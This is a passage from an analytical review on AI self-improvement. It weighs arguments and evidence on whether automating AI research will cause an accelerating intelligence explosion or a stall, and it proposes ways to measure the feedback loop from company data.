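This is reasonable evidence against a steep rise in difficulty between apes and humans. But brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, and we could only ask the question on a planet where intelligence evolved. The fossil record also ends at the human level. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence if improvement became much harder just beyond that point. That seems right, but improvement could still become too hard soon afterwards.

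### The Lucas critique

A simpler way to forecast AI is to extend past trends in chips or economic growth. Yudkowsky objects to this with an argument from economics called the *Lucas critique*. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised how economists used the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which lower unemployment came with higher inflation. They had observed this pattern while the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the pattern changed. Lucas concluded that if a new policy changes the behaviour that produced an old pattern, economists can't predict the policy's effect from that pattern and need a model of the behaviour itself.

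Moore's law is a similar pattern. It describes how fast human engineers improved chips while their brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks faster engineers should speed it up. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd if it still needed 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

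The Lucas critique is a good reason not to extend a trend over time once AI does the research. But we can't use it alone to estimate how much faster progress would become, because that also depends on how quickly the problems get harder and how long it takes to build factories and run experiments. Estimates of r partly avoid the critique by comparing progress with research effort instead of time, but the relationship between effort and progress could also change when the researchers are no longer human.

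### Hanson's many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008 on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, claimed that the processes that create improvements have almost never been improved themselves. For example, evolution produced cats, but cats did not change how evolution works, and the people who invented science have not redesigned the human brain. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code could also improve the process that creates its improvements.

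Hanson used history to test the idea that changes to the process of improvement matter most. If they do, growth should have sped up most with the start of natural selection and human culture, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. He thought perhaps two of five major events in the early fossil record fit this pattern. Growth later sped up by similar amounts with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Writing can hardly have caused farming, because few people could write.

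Yudkowsky replied that growth is a poor measure of how fast designs improve. If wolves evolve to hunt 20% better but need 10% more energy, a fixed number of rabbits will support fewer wolves. This is a fair objection to Hanson's test, but it makes the theory harder to check. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect these ideas to the historical record, they needed support from other data.

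In later posts (2011 and 2013), Hanson relied on research into economic growth, which finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Dozens of factors have affected growth over the past few million years, but large, lasting increases in the growth rate have happened only three times. AI that can redesign itself would be one more factor, and he saw no strong reason to expect it to let a single project overtake the world.

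In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson estimated from past transitions that the economy might one day double every week to every month, so he was not predicting a stall. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The two mainly disagreed about whether one AI system could suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In his 2013 summary of the debate, Kaj Sotala put Hanson's probability for this below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 10%.

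Hanson's view depends on two premises: no single discovery matters very much, and competitors soon learn of each one. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he expects intelligence to improve through many little things, as industry did. It also notes that he might change his mind if he saw single innovations greatly improve a system's performance.

The transformer saved far more compute in the largest models than any other change that Gundlach and colleagues studied, which supports Yudkowsky's view that some insights are very large. But the saving became so large only after years of growth in compute, and the transformer's inventors at Google published the design, so their competitors could use it too. These facts fit Hanson's view better. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better*, thinks that the importance of compute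 should have surprised Yudkowsky.

### What Chalmers and Bostrom assume

Chalmers makes the outcome depend on the proportionality thesis from the introduction, which holds that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, ten generations multiply intelligence by 2.6, and a hundred multiply it by almost 14,000. For growth to continue that far, the thesis has to keep holding at levels of intelligence that nobody has observed.

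The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adds that Chalmers's example of Alan Turing confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. It is also unclear whether the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves. The example shows that a great designer can build something remarkable, but a feedback loop requires him to build a better designer than himself.

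In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses an equation instead:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is design effort, adjusted for quality. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The table shows why it matters how recalcitrance changes. It assumes that the AI does all the design work, that its optimization power equals its intelligence, and that both intelligence and recalcitrance start at 1.

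| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 8 | Years to reach 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| Stays the same | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Falls in inverse proportion | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Growth is linear in the first row and exponential in the second. In the third, intelligence becomes infinite after one year.

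Bostrom's example of an explosion uses the third assumption. He supposes that AI ability has doubled every 18 months with constant human effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software. Each doubling adds twice as many units of ability as the last, so the effort needed per unit must have halved each time. Once the AI contributes as much as its human designers, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

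Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because chip research grew 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. The effort needed for each doubling has risen, but Bostrom's equation uses the effort needed for each added unit, and the effort per added transistor has fallen enormously. If intelligence were proportional to transistor density and AI did all the research, the corrected figures would still imply that intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

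Thorstad's other, stronger objection to this example is that intelligence is probably not proportional to transistor count. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Bostrom therefore can't use Moore's law to show that intelligence gets easier to improve.

### Will good ideas run out?

The hypothesis that Thorstad attacks requires AI to keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than any human, perhaps by as much as humans exceed mice. Thorstad points out that fast growth often doesn't last. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

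Much of Thorstad's case rests on falling research productivity. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than the people studying it. Even a small decline would add up to a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

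In Eth and Davidson's model, the number of AI researchers can grow faster than the difficulty of research, which is the usual answer to this argument. Thorstad notes that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, so his examples show that research gets harder, but not that it gets harder too fast for explosive growth.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for this answer. Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and energy. Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient at once, and a million AI researchers would help much less if they had to wait for any one of these inputs. But a bottleneck does not always stop acceleration right away. If AI can't speed up a tenth of the work, research can still become almost ten times faster before it reaches the limit.

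Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow progress, and cites forecasts that Moore's law has already ended or will end this decade. The AI chip price data in the earlier section do not yet show a slowdown, although such limits must matter eventually.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He considers science the closest existing example of a system that improves itself, since scientists use earlier discoveries and better tools to make new discoveries. The number of scientists has grown exponentially and their computers have become much faster, but Chollet thinks fields such as mathematics and medicine have progressed at a roughly steady pace. He attributes this to bottlenecks, diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more people. He expects self-improving AI to face similar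 problems.

Yudkowsky accepted much of this description in 2013. He notes that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, and doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. But he suspects that social causes make the average scientist contribute less as science grows. If so, AI systems that can copy what others have learned and do research without a large bureaucracy might avoid the slowdown. Thorstad thinks the problems themselves got harder, which would slow AI systems too.

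We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of scientists and the pace of science, because both explanations predict that more scientists will bring little extra progress. We would need to change how research is organised while keeping the problems the same, for example by having one group of AI researchers share everything they learn and the members of another work separately.

### Which past process is the right comparison?

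Authors compare AI with different things, and each comparison leads to a different forecast. Chollet compares AI with science, Hanson with farming and industry, Kurzweil with Moore's law, and Yudkowsky with evolution. Yudkowsky also mentions someone who compared it with prophecies of a new world, none of which have come true.

Psychologists have found that people often predict better by looking at similar cases than by thinking through the details. To predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping, for example, people should look at when they finished last year. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that the method works because one Christmas is much like another. When everyone compares AI to something different, it is probably not very similar to any of those things.

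Hanson denied in 2013 that he relied on a single analogy. He wanted people to use concepts that economists had already tested on many kinds of growth, because new ones that sound convincing are easy to invent. This is good advice, and later authors have followed it. Jones's equation comes from research on economic growth, and it can also represent AI replacing human researchers, a case Yudkowsky wanted to include. This is why the history of chips could imply a slowdown if the human workforce stays fixed and an acceleration if AI does the research.

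More data on evolution or farming probably won't settle the matter, because in neither case did the researchers improve themselves. Records from AI companies would be more useful. If they showed how much research each gain took before and after AI began doing a large share of the work, we could see whether the old relationship between research and gains still held.

### Are smarter researchers different from more researchers?

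In Hanson's best-known model of future growth, copies of human minds run on computers, so the main change is that there are more workers. Yudkowsky thinks this leaves out most of what matters. Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a large group who voted on each move. Yudkowsky concludes that larger and faster minds usually beat a larger number of minds, and that better-designed minds beat both. Hanson replied that leaving these effects out of a model did not mean he thought they were negligible.

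In his 2011 summary of their debate, Hanson argues instead that people overtook chimpanzees mainly because language and culture let them build up discoveries. A small difference between brains could then have had a huge effect. If this is right, we can learn more from human evolution about the benefits of sharing knowledge than about the benefits of a better brain.

Both views could be partly right, because culture depends on brains that can learn it. The feedback loop depends on how much more research a better AI does than extra copies of a worse one. Estimates of r based on the number of researchers can't measure this, because their data come almost entirely from adding people of similar ability.

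Companies could test whether many copies of an older AI system can match a newer one. They could give both systems the same research problems and the same amount of compute, and run as many copies of each as the compute allows. If the older system did as well, models of AI progress based on the number of researchers would be a good guide. If it did worse however many copies ran, those models would be missing an important source of progress. The result might differ between problems whose answers a computer can check and those that require judgement.

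### Who has the burden of proof?

Thorstad thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion must provide extraordinary evidence, because sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary. Until they do, he would assign an explosion a low probability. *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) discusses a similar argument from Hanson. He argues that companies are already more capable than any individual but improve only slowly, so we should start from a very low probability that an AI will suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else.

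Yudkowsky puts more of the burden of proof on sceptics. He argues that if they expect AI research to stall, they must also explain why human engineers, whose brains never improved, could make chips exponentially better for decades. To explain both, they need a reason why progress would get much harder just as AI takes over the research.

Stronger claims need more evidence. For growth to continue until AI exceeds us as we exceed mice, the feedback would have to stay strong through many rounds, and Thorstad is right that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom shows that it would. The claim that AI will make research several times faster for a few years is much weaker, and most of Thorstad's objections are compatible with it. Predicting a stall also requires evidence, because it assumes that the feedback will be too weak and that other inputs will not grow fast enough to compensate. Estimates of r fall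 on both sides of the threshold, so we should not treat either outcome as the default.

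## Which observations would tell a stall from an acceleration?

A graph of AI capability over time isn't enough to tell whether progress will stall or accelerate, because very different causes can produce the same curve. Two imaginary companies could both double their algorithmic efficiency every six months. At the first, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and r is 1. At the second, people do all the research and r is 0.5, so each doubling takes four times as much research as the last. The second company keeps pace by quadrupling its research effort every six months. Their graphs look identical until both companies stop adding staff and chips. The first then keeps doubling its efficiency every six months, while the second needs two years for its next doubling and eight years for the one after.

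A formula in Cunningham and colleagues shows why the curve is ambiguous. In the terms of Jones's equation,

rate at which growth speeds up = λ × growth rate of research effort − β × growth rate of efficiency

When growth is steady, the left side is zero, so the two terms on the right cancel. Both could be large or both could be small, and only a record of research effort shows which.

### How long would we have to wait?

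Suppose AI does all the research, every other input stays fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if r is a little below or above the threshold.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1.4 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

These differences are small compared with the errors in measured doubling times. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. That is an error of about 20% either way, for a trend that spans more than six doublings. Even if we could time each doubling that accurately, one would have to be about a third longer or a quarter shorter than another before we could detect the difference. The second doubling would just meet this threshold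 if r is 0.7, but we would have to wait for the third if r is 1.4. Either way, this would take 14 or 15 months.

In practice it would take longer, because we can't time single doublings that well. A week before that update, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is two doublings above the estimate. Models tested on the same tasks share much of this error, so comparisons between them are more reliable, but only if the tasks stay the same. When METR revised its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a 21% change, which is larger than the 18% difference between the first and second doublings when r is 1.4. Epoch AI also changed the statistical model behind the ECI in November 2026, so a comparison over time should take all its scores from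 one version.

A safer test is to wait until the pace has halved or doubled. The pace halves after 2.3 doublings if r is 0.7 and doubles after 3.5 if r is 1.4, which takes about 17 months in both cases. In tests on simulated data with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method detected a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, and a gradual change would presumably be harder to detect. Three or four doublings therefore seem like the minimum wait.

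The example uses doublings of algorithmic efficiency, which is even harder to measure than the time horizon. Ho's 80% interval for its growth, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, implies doubling times from 12 months down to about 2. All the doubling times in the first three columns of the table fall within that range. The time horizon can stand in for efficiency if it rises by a fixed percentage for every 1% gain in efficiency, because its growth rate would then halve or double on the same dates.

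### Five things to measure

Since the curve takes so long to give an answer, it makes sense to measure the parts of the feedback loop directly.

| Measurement | If progress is heading for a stall | If acceleration is self-sustaining | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per unit of research effort | The research needed for each doubling grows faster than the AI workforce | The AI workforce grows faster than the research needed | Leaving out inputs such as data or compute for experiments |
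| Research speed-up per point of capability | It stays below a threshold of roughly 15% per ECI point | It rises above the threshold and stays there | Counting faster coding as faster research |
| Time per turn of the loop | It stops shrinking, and each turn brings a smaller gain | It shrinks, or each turn brings a larger gain | More frequent releases that each improve less |
| Progress while compute is flat | It drops at first, then keeps slowing | It drops at first, then speeds up | A backlog of ideas from earlier experiments |
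| Narrow and broad capabilities | Gains on easily checked tasks fade or stop helping with other work | Both kinds of capability speed up | Tests that mostly cover easily checked tasks |

The 15% threshold comes from Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate r at 1 and the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The threshold would be 11% if r were 1.4, and 22% if r were 0.7. The speed-up has to apply to research as a whole. If AI makes coding four times as fast but coding takes up 30% of a project's time, the project gets only 29% faster.

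Measuring how long each turn of the research loop takes can show whether a jump in progress will continue. In Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), each turn includes steps that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten any single experiment unless the chips themselves are faster. If methods for dividing up research improve too slowly, automation might raise growth from, say, 50% a year to 150% and leave it there. Comparing only the years before and after automation would show an acceleration, and it would take at least one more year of data to show that growth had levelled off.

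The most direct test of the software feedback loop would be to see how AI progress changes when compute stops growing. In a simulation of automated AI research, Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. If that is right, progress would immediately fall to about half its former pace, even if the software loop was strong enough to accelerate. To tell a stall from an acceleration, researchers would have to see whether progress then sped up or slowed down from that new pace.

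If compute stopped growing, progress might take a while to slow down, because researchers would still have ideas from earlier experiments to use. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A few months of good progress on flat compute would therefore be weak evidence that progress could continue without new chips.

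### Temporary growth spurts

In the growth spurts described in the introduction, AI improves one part of a process until another part limits the whole. At first, such a spurt can look exactly like a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, and AI can improve a process that uses 95 of them but not one that uses the other 5. The compute needed for the first process halves on the schedule given above for r = 1.4.

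| Months from the start | Compute for the process AI improves | Total compute | Monthly growth in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 100 | |
| 6.0 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 11% |
| 10.9 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 13% |
| 15.0 | 11.9 | 16.9 | 14% |
| 18.3 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 14% |
| 21.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 12% |
| 23.2 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 10% |

After 15 months, an observer would have seen growth speed up twice in a row. But the total can never fall below 5 units, so overall efficiency can improve at most 20-fold. A real spurt would probably end sooner, because slower overall progress would also slow down the AI that does the research.

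By month 15, the process that AI improves has fallen from 95% to 70% of the total, so each further halving helps less. A company that tracked the cost of each part of training could see the limit coming while the growth rate was still rising.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs. They cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements early, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. If AI research as a whole works like this, we should expect progress to come in spurts.

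### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues explain that the feedback loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, not the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. This is why the narrow acceleration described in the introduction is possible. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

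A single score can hide a slowdown in some kinds of work. Suppose 70% of tests cover easily checked work, where progress speeds up from 10 points a year to 20, while progress on everything else slows from 10 points a year to 5. The average gain still rises from 10 points to 15.5. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks in their study probably favour areas such as mathematics and reasoning, so separate scores for work that needs human judgement would be useful.

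Economic data are a broader but slower test, because businesses take time to adopt new tools. A narrow acceleration might also turn into a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that is given only the task of raising benchmark scores but finds a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

### Delay and rising difficulty

A feedback loop can also be strong enough to accelerate before anyone could see the acceleration. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, much like the one for the spread of a disease:

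reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the share of that gain that reaches the next generation after testing, training and release. The hardness σ is how much the same improvement lowers productivity by using up easier discoveries. (It is not the elasticity of substitution, which has the same symbol.) If an improvement could raise productivity by 6%, half of that gain reaches the next generation, and rising difficulty lowers productivity by 2%, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5. A small lead in capability grows from one generation to the next if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

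The delay before an improvement feeds back into research affects how soon we could notice that the loop had crossed this threshold, but it doesn't change the threshold itself. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a six-month delay, and rising difficulty that lowers research productivity by 10% a year, Burtsev's equation implies that a small lead takes about 15 years to double. If capability advances ten times as fast, the lead doubles in a little over two years. However fast research goes, the doubling time can't fall below about ten months unless the delay gets shorter.

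Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. In the basic model, more staff or compute speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. The next table shows how long progress takes in five scenarios, all with a six-month delay. Capability starts at zero and approaches a fixed limit, and difficulty rises along the way. Burtsev uses 50% of that limit as a proxy for artificial general intelligence and 80% as a proxy for superintelligence.

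| Potential gain, *a* | Highest reproduction number | Years to the halfway point | Years to the 80% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

When *a* is 0.5, the reproduction number never comes close to 1, but progress still reaches the 80% point 22 years earlier. When *a* is 3, the reproduction number barely passes 1 and falls back below it well before the halfway point, yet progress reaches the halfway point in about half the time. So even a large speed-up from AI research would not prove that the loop could sustain itself. In every scenario, rising difficulty eventually pushes the reproduction number below 1, although a new scientific idea could raise the limit and start another acceleration. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the possibilities, and nobody has measured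 *a* or χ.

Under the model, data from one company may also be too narrow to tell a stall from an acceleration. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, and each company's improvements add 0.3 at the other. Their combined number is 1.1. Each company's own records would point to a stall while the industry was accelerating.

### Experiments and company records

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had already got most of what they could from theory and historical data, and that experiments would now teach them more. They proposed three:

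- **Data.** Researchers would measure how much progress comes from better training data. One way would be to train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data. Ho and Whitfill think an intelligence explosion would be less likely if data explained most of the gains.
- **Compute.** Different researchers would get randomly chosen compute budgets. If those with small budgets found almost as many improvements, a fixed supply of chips would be less of an obstacle.
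- **Scale.** Researchers would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Random budgets would avoid a problem with historical data, where companies may have given the most compute to their most promising researchers. But the last experiment needs enough compute for a training run as large as the leading companies', so few organisations could do it. Ho and Whitfill also accept that experiments may not settle the matter, since researchers could still interpret the results with a flawed model.

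Trammell suggests another experiment, in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same problem for a fixed time. The results would show when extra agents start repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. Without a fixed time, the agents would use up the easy improvements, and it would be difficult to tell whether progress had slowed because they were repeating each other's work or because the remaining improvements were harder to find.

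AI companies could answer many of these questions from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues consider the most important unknowns to be how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending, and how much AI contributes to research. For the first, they ask companies to publish the compute behind models released since 2024 and to measure efficiency at several scales. For the second, they ask for spending on experiments and on running AI researchers, along with the numbers of researchers and engineers at each level of seniority. Total spending would also help, but only with an index of research prices, because compute gets cheaper while wages do not.

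The third gap is the hardest to fill. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model, and tests of AI systems on real training problems instead of benchmark questions. They also want interviews with staff about what AI does badly.

One of the less expensive proposals is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If they expected 10% more progress from doubling either one but 80% more from doubling both, that would suggest labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other. The answers would be opinions, but from people who decide how to allocate researchers and compute. Repeating the survey every year could show whether compute was becoming a tighter limit on progress.

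### When a pause looks like a stall

Companies or governments may also slow AI down on purpose. Suppose that the best ECI score normally rises by 15 points a year, and the leading companies stop all training for three months. The gain that year would be about 11 points, which looks like a 25% slowdown. If researchers kept improving algorithms during the pause, the next models might catch up with the old trend within nine months. Progress over those nine months would average 20 points a year and look like an acceleration, but neither change would be evidence for or against diminishing returns.

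We could tell a pause from a technical stall by looking at how much training and research companies do. In a technical stall, they do as much as before but get less from it, while in a pause they do less training or research, and the return on each unit of effort can stay the same. Outsiders would need to know when training runs started and stopped, and how much compute they used. Release dates are not enough, because a company may hold back a finished model, or a shortage of power or chips may delay a release while research continues as usual.

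A long pause would be harder to classify. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration that was technically possible. Even minor obstacles to releasing models could reduce revenue, which would leave less money for chips and slow later progress. A pause lasting years would count as a stall as defined in the introduction, but it would not show that better algorithms had become too hard to find. To learn that, we would have to check whether researchers were still finding improvements in the smaller experiments the pause allowed.

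## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show?

AI companies keep most of their research records private, but they have published enough for a rough estimate of the feedback loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues made one in September 2026 using the three-factor condition described earlier, which says that acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three factors is above 1.

The first factor, r, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year by the 2024 estimate, and staff and compute for experiments both also grew about threefold a year. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, so one more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15% to reach the threshold from the last section. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research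 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from what engineers reported. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and by the time it was released, Anthropic's staff had reported that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

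Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not strong enough yet. Research would have had to become almost 12 times as fast over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

### How easily the verdict changes

The calculation fits in one line:

strength of the loop = r × slope × ln(research speed-up) / ECI points gained

With their numbers, this is 1 × 6.5 × 1.386 / 16, or 0.56, which is below the threshold of 1. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

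| Change | Research gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 1.18 |
| It grows 1.5-fold a year, an estimate for small training runs | 42% | 0.21 |
| Staff doubles each year instead of tripling, and is half the budget | 13% | 0.69 |
| Ten times the compute adds 9 ECI points, not 15 | 26% | 0.34 |
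| Research became twice as fast, not four times | 15% | 0.28 |
| Research became 12 times as fast | 15% | 1.01 |

Every new value in the table except the last is, or is close to, an estimate that some researcher has defended, and the results range from a fifth of the threshold to just above it. Some of the changes should also be made together. As the section on language models explained, a lower slope for compute implies faster algorithmic progress, because algorithms must then account for more of the rise in scores. With a slope of 9 points and tenfold algorithmic progress, the strength is 0.71.

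The estimate of r leaves out the fastest-growing input, the use of AI models in research. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute used for internal coding rose a hundredfold within six months, which would be 10,000-fold over a year if it continued. If running AI models took even 10% of the research budget, research effort would then be growing almost sevenfold a year instead of threefold, and dividing the growth rates would give an r of only 0.6. But that would compare the research effort of 2026 with the algorithmic progress of 2024. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure because nobody outside the companies knows the budget shares.

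A bigger problem is that the fourfold gain is in people's own work, while the formula is based on the gain in all research effort, including experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff time counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in it raises the total by only 59%, and the loop's strength falls to 0.19. It would then have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam argues that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong. He still expects very fast progress, though, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

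The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the first 10 points made research 1.5 times as fast and the last 6 brought it to four times, the average would still be 9% per point, but over the last 6 points it would be about 18%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

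### Estimating the loop from budgets

Surveys are not the only way to estimate the missing factor. Cunningham and colleagues also describe AI labour as

AI labour = C^γ × K

where K is the compute that runs AI researchers, C is capability (the exponential of the ECI score) and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. They take a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 study. At those values, a model that scores one point higher is worth as much as 16% to 35% more copies of the old one.

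The gain in research effort per point is γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI. If γ is 0.3, that share must be about half for the gain to reach 15%. If γ is 0.15, the gain would be just short of 15% even for a company that spent its whole research budget on running AI.

We can't work out this share from OpenAI's hundredfold rise, because the share could have gone from 0.1% to 10% of research compute or from 0.5% to 50%. The estimate of γ is also old and combines two studies that used different tasks and models. It probably misses much of the value of abilities that no number of weaker copies could supply.

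### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on the share of its research that AI does. Its R&D Automation Index sorts work by Epoch AI's automation levels. At level 3, AI collaborates with people, and at level 4, it leads a task from start to finish under supervision. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that levels 3 and 4 together covered more than 90%.

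A rising share of this kind does not measure how much faster research has become. If AI took over 26% of a fixed list of tasks and did them instantly, the company would finish the list 1.35 times as fast. But the list may have grown. Suppose people used to do 100 tasks a week, and AI now does 35 more that nobody would have bothered with. AI would lead 26% of the work without replacing anyone, and the extra tasks might be worth little. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

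Other figures from Anthropic have similar gaps. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company. Anthropic also ran a more relevant test, of research judgement, which compared the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one a person had chosen. gentic.news reports success rates of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

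Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far, but that is weak evidence while the inputs are still growing.

OpenAI has said less about its own speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. This target is little evidence of how strong the loop is now.

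### Can staff judge their own speed-up?

The fourfold figure in the calibration comes from a poll Anthropic took in March 2026. According to gentic.news, 130 research staff answered, and their median estimate was about four times as much output. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 ECI points, those gains equal a compound increase of 2% to 4% per point.

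People are not good at estimating this. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. An influential 2025 study had found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive.

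Even so, the self-reports have kept rising. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model put their own gain at around 12 times, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If total research effort had also doubled between the two models, the loop would have passed the threshold only if the newer model scored less than 4.5 ECI points higher. If staff time is only a third of research effort, the difference would have had to be less than 1.5 points. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

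### An outside look at Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models themselves improve is more reliable. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on compute and training, and interviews with researchers. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI progress is speeding up.

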